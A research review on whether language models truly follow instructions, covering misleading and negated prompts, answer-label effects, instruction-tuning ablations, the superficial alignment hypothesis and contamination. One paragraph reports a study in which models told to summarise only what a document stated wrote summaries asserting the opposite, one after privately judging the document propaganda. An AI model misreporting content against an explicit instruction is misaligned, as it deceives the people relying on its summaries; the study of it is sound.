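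The models were much more sensitive to the words they had to answer with than to the instruction. After 32 examples, one small model's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower if it had to say "no" when the second passage followed from the first and "yes" when it didn't. A 3-billion-parameter T0 model learned faster when it was misleadingly asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and had to answer yes or no than when it was given a proper instruction and had to answer "cat" or "dog". A person who understood the instruction would have little trouble learning to say "cat" for yes. These models seem to have relied on a fairly shallow pattern, in which two passages and a yes-or-no answer mean that the task is to judge whether one passage follows from the other.

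The default task may itself have been simpler than inference. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained a small model called RoBERTa on 16 examples per answer, then tested it on pairs of sentences that share most of their words. The model was right 98.7% of the time when the second sentence followed from the first, but only 7.4% of the time when it didn't. It judged, for example, that "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president advised the doctor". A model like this would seem to obey an instruction about inference when it was only comparing words. Webson and Pavlick report that their own models did reasonably well on the same test set, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain their results. But because a model can take such a shortcut, a good score under the correct instruction is weak evidence that it is doing the task described.

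Webson and Pavlick (2022) concluded that their results cast doubt on whether models use instructions as people do, although they did not test any people. They considered whether the models were simply ignoring the prompts, but rejected this because the models learned more slowly with null prompts and some misleading ones.

### What people do with the same prompts

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave lightly edited versions of 22 of the prompts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers combined the prompts with pairs of passages to make 194 items. Each participant saw only one item, followed by four control questions, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier items. The researchers received 597 responses and excluded 93 from people who finished all five questions in less than about 33 seconds.

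They also fixed a weakness of the earlier study. For the misleading prompts, they chose pairs on which following the instruction and doing the default task always gave opposite answers. In one pair, the passage explained that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the sentence after it called a female rabbit a buck. Asked whether the two had lots of words in common, a participant who followed the instruction would say yes, while one who judged whether the sentence followed from the passage would say no.

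People given an irrelevant prompt mostly still judged whether one passage followed from the other. After a complaint about Middle English grammar, 79% of their answers were correct for that task, compared with 83% for both T0++ and Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned model), 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Without a usable instruction, people chose the most obvious task for two passages and a yes-or-no question, and the models' answers were consistent with the same choice.

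People generally followed misleading prompts. When they were asked whether two passages had the same meaning, none of their answers matched the answer for inference. With the same prompt, all of T0++'s and GPT-4's answers matched it, as did 60% of Flan-T5's and GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 did unusually badly on this prompt. Across all ten misleading prompts, it came closer to people than the other models did, but how often it followed the instruction varied a great deal between prompts, and each model was tested on only five items per prompt.

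The original criticism therefore holds for misleading prompts but not for irrelevant ones. People also perform well with irrelevant prompts, so when a model does too, that is no sign that it fails to understand instructions. Good performance with misleading prompts is still a problem for T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent for GPT-3.5. Flan-T5 might have kept performing natural language inference because its training included that task, but T0++ did the same without such training.

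People may pick up default tasks as well. In a small pilot by Webson and colleagues, 29 workers who had never taken part in language research followed misleading instructions more closely than an earlier group of 67 unscreened workers. The researchers called the comparison inconclusive, but it fits the idea that workers who have judged inference in many earlier studies expect to do so again.

### Asking for the opposite

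Changing one word can reverse a request while leaving the rest of the prompt almost unchanged. Jang, Ye and Seo did this in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), using nine datasets of common-sense problems, unfinished passages and factual questions. The original prompts asked for the correct answer or an appropriate ending, and the negated prompts asked for an incorrect answer or an inappropriate ending. The researchers tested GPT-3 in four sizes and OPT, a similar family of base models.

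Larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones. The average of the two scores stayed close to 50% at every size, which is what a model would get by ignoring the negation. For example, if a model picks the correct option for 80% of questions under the original prompt and picks the same options under the negated prompt, it is right on only the other 20% of the negated questions. A larger model that picks the correct option 90% of the time would score 90% and 10%, so knowing more answers made a model look worse at following instructions on this test.

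Jang and colleagues gave samples from three of the datasets to three 13-year-olds, who scored 31.3 percentage points higher than the best method tried on the models. InstructGPT did slightly better than GPT-3 on negated prompts, but its larger versions also did worse than its smaller ones. Training small models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered their scores on the original prompts by about as much. The training seems to have given them a new default task instead of teaching them to respond to the word "incorrect".

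Jang and colleagues conjecture that requests for wrong answers are so rare in ordinary text that a large model treats the negation as a mistake and answers as if it weren't there. In the Bayesian account of task choice, this would mean that the prior for answering correctly was too strong for one word to overturn.

Four years later, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) found that size had the opposite effect. The study tested five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment (positive or negative), or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each instruction had three versions, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour.

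A model can fail to give the original answer because it obeyed or because it never knew that answer. To separate the two, Farajidizaji and Raina count only the questions the model gets right when asked normally:

failure rate = P(original answer under the altered instruction | correct answer under the standard instruction)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when asked normally. When told to choose wrong options, it still chooses the right one for 20 of those 80 questions and for 4 of the other 20. Its failure rate is 20/80, or 25%. A weaker model gets only 30 questions right normally. When told to choose wrong options, it still chooses the right one for 21 of those 30 and for 3 of the other 70. Both models choose the right option 24 times out of 100, but the weaker one fails to follow the instruction on 21 of the 30 questions it could answer, a failure rate of 70%.

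The failure rates below are percentages, averaged over the three wordings. RACE-Middle contains reading-comprehension questions, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. Rotten Tomatoes contains film reviews, and FinancialPhraseBank contains sentences from financial news. MAWPS and MultiArith contain arithmetic problems.

| Altered instruction | Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
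| Choose a wrong option | RACE-Middle | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| Choose a wrong option | ARC-Challenge | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| Give the opposite sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| Give the opposite sentiment | FinancialPhraseBank | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| Double the answer | MAWPS | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
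| Double the answer | MultiArith | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

The multiple-choice results are the easiest to interpret. A model choosing at random among four options would be correct 25% of the time, so the 9-billion-parameter model's score on RACE-Middle could have come from guessing. The largest model scored 4.15%, which is too low to be explained by guessing. To avoid the right answer so consistently, it had to work out which answer was right and then use the instruction to choose a different one.

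Failure rates could depend heavily on the wording of the instruction, which the averages don't show. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three versions of the instruction. This is possible only if the model nearly always obeyed at least one version and nearly always ignored at least one other. All three versions meant the same thing, so a model that had worked out what the user wanted should have treated them alike. The largest model was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of about one point on the same dataset.

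On the arithmetic problems, the failure rate can make a model that is bad at doubling look obedient, because an answer that is neither the original number nor its double doesn't count as a failure. Some of the rates are also based on very few problems. The 2-billion-parameter model solved about 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems under the standard instruction, so its failure rate of 21.51% means little. The largest model solved about 175, which makes its rise to 17.73% harder to dismiss, although that figure also varied between wordings. The same model had low failure rates on the other two arithmetic datasets, and Farajidizaji and Raina don't know why it did worse on MultiArith.

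The researchers also did not let the models write out their reasoning before answering. For the multiple-choice and sentiment questions, they read the answer directly from the probabilities of the first token. The model therefore had to find the correct answer and reverse it in a single step. A person who had to blurt out opposites might also fail. The smaller models may sometimes have failed because they could not carry out the request, rather than because they ignored it.

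This doesn't explain why the two studies found opposite effects of size. They used different models, prompts and scoring, and the Qwen models' post-training was much more recent. Instruction tuning alone can't be the reason, because InstructGPT had it too.

### The strongest models and their habits

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested larger commercial models on 1,012 questions in English and Chinese, all of which go against habits that models learn in post-training. Some call for deliberate mistakes. In an example from the 2025 preprint, the user lists ten easy questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and asks the model to answer them all but get only five right. This is harder to obey than a request for one wrong answer, because the model has to keep count.

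On the English questions of this type, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.91%, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus 90.32%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.02% and OpenAI's GPT-5 75.27%. All four write out reasoning before they answer. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 30.82%. Of two versions of the same large Qwen3 model, the one that reasons first scored 58.42% and the other 21.86%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first but scored only 32.62%. Still, the comparison suggests that many models can interpret a reversed instruction, yet produce the usual answer if they don't reason first.

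These models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The newer models may well do better, but that isn't certain, since in this group GPT-5 followed such instructions less reliably than the older o3-mini.

A strong model may also disobey because post-training has taught it a competing priority. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that were explicitly told to report only what a document stated. Some of their summaries stated the opposite of the document's claim, with no sign of the correction. One model identified the document as fabricated propaganda in its written reasoning, then produced an unfaithful summary. The paper attributes this to alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models honest and harmless, and argues that the models understood the instruction but a learned priority overrode it. A model's written reasoning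 is not a complete record of how it reached its answer, but the example still shows why researchers can't treat all disobedience as a failure to understand.

### Changing only the answer labels

A change to an instruction that doesn't alter the request should also have no effect. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same multiple-choice questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. They told the models to pick the correct option and respond with only its letter, number or Roman numeral.

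The average score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, was 63.06% with numbers, 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 80.60% with numbers and 8.40% with Roman numerals. Lost knowledge can't explain that drop. Lim and Lim counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched the right label, so a model that gave the right option in another form got no credit. The gap mostly reflects the form of the answers, which the instruction often failed to control.

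Some models did much better. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored between 78.72% and 79.91% with all three kinds of label. When Lim and Lim removed the instruction and left only the question and its options, the model's score fell by less than 2 points with numbers but by 26 points with Roman numerals. The question and options showed that the user wanted an answer, but not that it should be a bare Roman numeral. The model needed the instruction for that, and usually followed it.

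In another test, Lim and Lim kept the instruction but deleted the text of every option, leaving four empty labels. Guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 23.34% with numbers, but only 13.90% with letters and 12.97% with Roman numerals, because many of their responses were not valid labels. Lim and Lim take this as proof that models can't carry out a simple directive. That is a harsh reading, because a helpful person might well have pointed out that none of the options was correct, and the scoring would have counted that reply as a failure too.

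### What obedience reveals about intent

If a model gives the correct answer when asked for it and reliably avoids that answer when asked for a wrong one, the content of the instruction controls its behaviour, because the question is the same in both cases. The largest Qwen3.5 model does this on multiple-choice questions. It is hard to see how it could if it merely did whatever task usually goes with an exam question. This counts against the shallow version of pattern completion, though only for models like this one and requests this simple.

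Passing a multiple-choice test that asks for an incorrect answer is not evidence that the model worked out what a person wanted. A short program could also pass by finding the correct option and choosing another letter whenever the prompt contained the word "incorrect".

People usually want a wrong answer for a reason, and the reason affects which one they want. A teacher writing a quiz needs wrong options that a careless pupil might choose, while someone testing a marking program may prefer an obviously wrong answer. Farajidizaji and Raina accept any wrong option, so a model that understood what the teacher wanted would score no higher than one that picked a wrong option at random.

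A model that follows explicit requests well can also fail to notice unstated ones. Claude 4 Opus, which did very well when asked to make mistakes, scored only 29.63% in English on another part of Zhang and colleagues' test, in which the question itself contains an error. In one example from *Inverse IFEval*, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to reject them all, so the model has to realise that the user would rather hear about the mistake than receive one of the four letters.

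Working out what someone wants can even make a person follow an instruction less closely. In another pilot by Webson and colleagues, students each answered 32 items with the same instruction throughout. One group had to judge whether sentences were grammatically correct and received no feedback. Because nearly all the sentences were grammatical, one student began to doubt the instruction and decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement". From then on, the student also judged whether each sentence was true according to the passage before it, which was the task the researchers had in mind.

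## Experiments on what instruction tuning teaches

A base model often treats an instruction as text to continue. When Wei and colleagues asked FLAN's base model to translate "The dog runs." into French, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". After instruction tuning, models usually do what a request asks, even if the tuning included no tasks of that type. Tuning might teach a model to act on what an instruction's words mean. It might only teach the model what answers look like, for example that a question about a film review calls for one word rather than another review. Or it might bring out an ability that the model had already acquired by predicting text.

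Instruction tuning may teach a model to read instructions, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with ablations, which remove or corrupt one part of the training to see whether the result depends on it. In the first case, tuning should fail when the instructions in the training data are missing or corrupted. In the second, almost any training that gets the model to reply should work.

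### FLAN without its instructions

Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether FLAN improved because of the instructions or just because it had practised many tasks. They tuned one version on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", with no mention of translation. For another version, they put the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. They then tested both on four types of task that the tuning had left out. These are the scores:

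| Tuned with | Tested with | Inference | Reading comprehension | Factual questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

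Training with instructions helped a lot. FLAN scored 18 points higher than the version trained on bare inputs, though part of that gap may arise because that version was given instructions only in testing. The version given dataset names in both training and testing avoids this mismatch, and it still scored 8 points below FLAN. It did better than FLAN only on inference, largely because of a dataset with just 56 test examples. However, a dataset's name gives less information about a new task than an instruction does, so the 8-point gap may not come entirely from what FLAN learned in tuning.

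The variety of tasks mattered more than the variety of wording. Wei and colleagues tested a model on three types of task that they had left out of its tuning. Its average score rose from 49.9 when they tuned it on one cluster of other tasks to 63.5 when they used seven. Using more datasets from each cluster also improved performance by almost 10%. But writing ten instruction templates for each dataset instead of one made very little difference, which is surprising if tuning mainly teaches a model to interpret wording.

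The effect of tuning also depended on model size. It improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Another explanation may be that only the large base models had an ability that tuning could expose. Even the largest FLAN model failed at some simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead of answering it.

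### How much of the gain is answer format

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) examined which parts of an instruction matter during training. They tuned T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. A full prompt contained a task definition, one or two worked examples and an input.

One experiment stripped down the task definitions. Tasks with a fixed set of answers kept only the list of answers, so instructions for judging the sentiment of a review became something like "positive, negative". Tasks that called for free text had no definition at all. Models trained and tested with the stripped definitions did almost as well as models trained and tested with full ones.

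In another experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but gave each training prompt one worked example with a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, the models did almost as well as those trained with correct examples. With 200 items, correct examples gave a slight advantage. The test prompts contained correct examples, and when the researchers replaced these with wrong ones, all the models did worse. The models therefore used the examples in the test prompts, even though it had hardly mattered whether the training examples were correct.

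Kung and Peng then looked at where the improvement came from. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, untuned T5 was right 12.78% of the time, and 27% of its outputs were permitted answers. After tuning on one item per task, 97% of its outputs were permitted answers and 43% were right, about the same as the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted answer at random. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52%. Tuning on 200 items therefore added about 39 points, of which about 30 could have come from guessing in the right format.

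Formatting errors can lower a model's score, so a score near the guessing rate doesn't prove that the model is guessing. T0, the instruction-tuned family that mostly kept judging inference when given misleading prompts, scored 34.03% on these tasks, below the guessing rate. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted answers, it scored 51.31%.

The experiment with stripped definitions is also weaker evidence about zero-shot answers than it seems. Every prompt had worked examples, so a model could learn the task from them without the definition. FLAN's test prompts had no examples, which may be why removing instructions from its training hurt performance much more.

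A model may also use instructions that it could have managed without. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without training it further on their own tasks. With stripped definitions, its score fell by 3.4 points on tasks with fixed answers and by 9.6 points on free-text tasks, even though each prompt included an example, so Alpaca was evidently using the definitions. When they instead tuned Alpaca's base model, LLaMA, on their tasks, using stripped definitions in both training and testing lowered its score by only about 3 points.

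Kung and Peng did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters or models trained with reinforcement learning. They also say that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they did not study.

### Tuning with noisy instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (October 2025), Alajrami, Tan and Aletras tested the effect of corrupting the training instructions instead of removing them. They tuned four base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 123,000 examples. In some versions of the data, they altered every instruction by removing words like "the" and "of", or by shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. They left the accompanying inputs intact.

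Tuning on altered instructions did little harm and sometimes seemed to help. On the exam questions in MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.1% after tuning on clean instructions and 78.6% after tuning on altered ones. When all the test instructions were altered too, it scored 71.4% after tuning on clean instructions and 72.8% after tuning on altered ones. In a more extreme test, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned this way scored 62.3% on a set of hard reasoning problems, compared with 60.9% after tuning on clean instructions.

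Alajrami and colleagues suggest that a model may infer the task largely from the input. That fits the earlier evidence about default tasks, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% on the same reasoning problems, and tuning lowered its score whether or not the instructions made sense. Since the model could already do well on these problems without tuning, they can't reveal much about what tuning needs. The main results also came from prompts with worked examples. In addition, a shuffled instruction still contains useful words. For example, a reader can tell what "French sentence the into translate" is asking for.

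### Tuning on answers alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen prompts and responses, but replaced every instruction with an empty string. Training could therefore only make the responses more probable in general, not in reply to a particular request, such as one for a tiramisu recipe. They then tested the models without worked examples.

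They compared the resulting models with models tuned on the full LIMA pairs. A language model judged which of two answers to each instruction was better, with a correction for length, so equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The untuned Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters won 2.4% of the time against its fully tuned version, and 43.3% after tuning on responses alone.

One possible explanation is that many responses begin by repeating the request, which would put the instructions back into the training data. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of the responses did this. When they removed most of the repetition and tuned OLMo, another 7-billion-parameter model, it still won 43.3% of the time.

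They also tried tuning on a single narrow task. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won against its instruction-tuned rival:

| Training data | Llama-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems written from titles | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
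| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model tuned only to write poems from their titles could answer a question about how the US states got their names without writing in verse. The maths-tuned model used the style of its training data for requests that resembled maths problems. For most other requests it gave an ordinary answer, though it often ended with four hash signs and a whole number, as the maths solutions had. The chess-tuned models were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game.

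These models must have learned how requests relate to answers mostly in pretraining, since the tuning data contained nothing about how to answer a question about state names. They could have learned this without purpose-made instruction data in the pretraining text. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, but ordinary web pages contain plenty of questions with answers.

Hewitt and colleagues looked for this relation directly in the base models. They took pairs of instructions and checked how often a model satisfied

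p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

where the other response was a good answer to the other instruction. The untuned Llama-2 model did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned one 77.4%. A base model can therefore prefer the right answer to a wrong one while giving both a very low probability, because it expects some other kind of text to come next. Tuning on responses could then work by making answers in general more probable.

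This test is easy to pass, though. Two random instructions are usually about different things, so a model could rank the tiramisu recipe above advice about car insurance just because the recipe contains the word "tiramisu". A harder test would compare answers to two different requests about tiramisu. The response-tuned models' written answers are better evidence, because matching the topic would rarely be enough to beat a model trained on the full pairs.

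### Three rules and no training

Hewitt and colleagues then got a base model to follow instructions without training it at all. They wrote a small program that scores every possible next token, and combined its probabilities with those of the base model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the probabilities multiply, a token is likely only if both sources support it. The program turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a score of s multiplies a token's weight by eˢ.

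Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 60%, "The" 30% and "Some" 10%. The rules give "I" a score of −3 and the other two a score of 0. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, multiplying each probability by e raised to its score gives weights of about 0.03, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 7%, 70% and 23%. The rules have made "I" unlikely, but "The" is still three times as likely as "Some", as it was in the base model.

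The first rule makes the model more likely to stop as the answer gets longer. The second penalises any token that the answer already contains. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example lowering "I" and "We", which base models often used to start an unnecessary refusal. With all three rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about as many as it won after tuning on maths or poetry. Without the stopping rule it won 10.4%, without the repetition rule 14.3%, and without the token changes 16.3%.

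None of the rules depends on the instruction, so if an answer suits the request, that must be because of the base model. However, Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, so the rules reflect some human knowledge of how base models go wrong. The answers were also far from perfect. Of three that the researchers printed, they considered only one really good, an explanation of kickball.

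### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from the 2023 paper that introduced LIMA, holds that tuning mostly exposes existing abilities. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, quote its claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". On this view, alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches the model which formats to use with people. The LIMA paper's main evidence was that about 1,000 examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well.

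Later in 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues supported the hypothesis by comparing models token by token. Hewitt and colleagues report that in this comparison a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good answer. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as transitional words. Lin and colleagues also got base models to follow instructions without training, using a carefully written prompt and a few examples. But a small number of changes can be hard to get right. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. With their three rules, they try to show that the changes needed for instruction following are simple.

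Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that this evidence comes mainly from chatbot-style conversation, where style matters a lot. They tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new maths problems and the maths model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24%. A judge can evidently prefer an answer because it sounds like a chatbot's, even when it is wrong. This is less of a concern for the response-tuned models of Hewitt and colleagues, which learned their style from the same answers as the models they were compared with.

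Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. This is good evidence that tuning affects more than style, but weaker evidence that it teaches a model what people are asking for, because a model that gets a maths problem wrong has usually still tried to solve it.

### Measuring how much tuning adds

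Part of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a measurement. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, if the program can also use a model with weights θ

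Their version of the hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large but the second is small when θ is a pretrained model. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their lengths. These measurements are upper limits, since a shorter program might exist. A program's length includes its code and any training examples, extra weights or prompts it needs, in compressed form.

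Some of the programs are very short. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised its score to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. These results are consistent with the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues that a good score may need very little new information, while the best possible score needs much more.

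Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured instruction following, using requests where a computer can check whether the model complied. No program they tried got a 7-billion-parameter model with random weights above 26.6%. After pretraining, the best score was 68.5%, but reaching it took a program of about 3 megabytes. After post-training, making the program larger than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. These figures suggest that post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible. Part of this effect may simply come from the post-training data, which included training data for this test and for the maths test.

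### If tuning adds little

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that instruction tuning creates a model's ability to understand requests. A base model that follows instructions after training on poems, or with the help of three rules, must already have had much of that ability. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, instead describes the ability in language models as "externally added by additional training". Tuning may still improve how a model uses an instruction. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that tuning sharpens the model's attention to the instruction's tokens, and FLAN did better when its training included instructions than when it didn't.

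The same results don't show that models fail to understand requests. If tuning teaches little more than a format, the model may lack that ability, or it may have acquired it before tuning. Kung and Peng did not settle which, since they did not study how well pretrained models already understand instructions. The results weaken the octopus argument more, because it exempts models like InstructGPT on the assumption that post-training taught them what people want. That assumption looks doubtful if a base model can answer a wide range of requests after training that never paired a request with its answer.

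But a model could find the right answer to a request without inferring what the person wants. Task complexity can't distinguish these abilities, because it measures how much information a programmer no longer has to supply when using the model, regardless of the form that information takes. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up replies in a giant table, would also make the remaining program very short. A base model could have learned a general way of working out what people want, or a very large number of patterns linking kinds of request to kinds of answer. Either would let it answer the question about US states after tuning on poems, because people had asked and answered that question many times.

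## Tests with instructions unlikely to be in the training data

A model that correctly follows an instruction in its training data could have recalled the answer or worked it out, and the answer would look the same either way. An instruction unlike anything in the training data rules out the simplest kind of recall. The model could still be completing a pattern, but the pattern would have to be abstract, such as the relation between a set of rules and a text that obeys them.

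### Checking that a task is new

Even when a prompt contains no worked examples, the training text may contain thousands, a problem called task contamination. To look for it, Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared how GPT-3 models and several open models did on datasets released before and after the developers gathered each model's training text, controlling for difficulty. A model can't have learned from a dataset released after that point. The models did better on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have leaked into the training text, they rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Such a program would score 70% on a set of film reviews if 70% of them were favourable.

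These results suggest that much of the models' apparent ability to follow instructions came from training on the task. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would do.

Li and Flanigan also searched training data for examples of the tasks, tried to get the models to reproduce such examples, and used a membership inference attack, which tests whether a model's behaviour reveals that a certain text was in its training data. These methods are better at finding contamination than at ruling it out, because most companies keep their training data secret, a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, and a model may have learned from an example that it can't recite. Dates are more reliable, but they only show that a dataset is new. The task it tests may still be decades old, as it would be for a new set of film reviews.

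Even made-up test material may already be in a model's training data. Psychologists have long tested whether children know a rule of grammar by asking them for the plural of an invented word such as "wug". *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) checked 1,339 nonsense words against GPT-2's training text and found both the singular and the plural of 765 of them, or 57%.

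### Familiar tasks in new words

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) found that a change of wording was enough to cause problems for instruction-tuned models. They had 36 graduate students who worked on language processing write 319 new instructions for existing tests, and compared these with instructions that the models had seen during tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with seen and then with new instructions. The overall figures also include multiple-choice questions.

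| Model | Overall | Yes-or-no tasks | Choosing a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 57.3 → 54.2 | 66.5 → 61.1 | 55.6 → 52.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 61.4 → 59.2 | 65.6 → 63.6 | 58.7 → 55.9 |
| T0++, 11B | 52.6 → 49.8 | 66.1 → 54.7 | 42.0 → 41.4 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 44.1 → 38.5 | 53.8 → 52.4 | 32.1 → 16.4 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 49.1 → 43.9 | 57.9 → 54.1 | 36.7 → 22.7 |

The overall losses were modest, but three of the drops on particular types of task were larger than 10 points. Increasing Flan-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters did not shrink the gap. The models lost little on the exam questions in MMLU. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the students' instructions for MMLU were closer, in the largest Flan-T5 model's hidden states, to instructions it had seen than their instructions for the other tests were. The models seem to have coped better with new instructions the more the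 wording resembled what they had seen before.

The same researchers also gave the largest Flan-T5 model instructions from its tuning data that belonged to a completely different task. On average, it did better with these than with correct instructions it had never seen. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model recognised instructions without reading them, because the wrong instructions did ask for answers in the right format. Models can often guess the task from the input. If this one did, it may have needed the instruction mainly for the format, which a familiar instruction could supply more reliably.

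This comparison is hard to repeat on current commercial models because outsiders seldom know which instructions were in their training. Farajidizaji and Raina's tests of reversed instructions give only indirect evidence. The largest model treated different wordings of one request almost alike, but the tests did not compare wordings seen in training with unseen ones.

### Familiar tasks with one assumption changed

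Another approach is to keep a familiar task but change an assumption that is usually left unstated. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with eleven tasks, which they called counterfactual. In one, the model had to add numbers in base nine instead of base ten. To add 27 and 62 in base nine, first 7 and 2 make nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100. The answer 89 can't be right, because base nine has no digit 9, and a model that gives it has done the default task, addition in base ten.

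GPT-4 and the other models in the study could do many of the altered tasks to some extent, but consistently did substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had grasped the changed assumption, for example by asking which number comes after another in base nine, where 20 follows 18. A model that passes this check but still adds badly has probably understood the instruction but can't carry it out reliably. Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine. A drop in accuracy therefore suggests that a skill is partly tied to the conditions in which the model learned it, but doesn't show that the model ignored the request.

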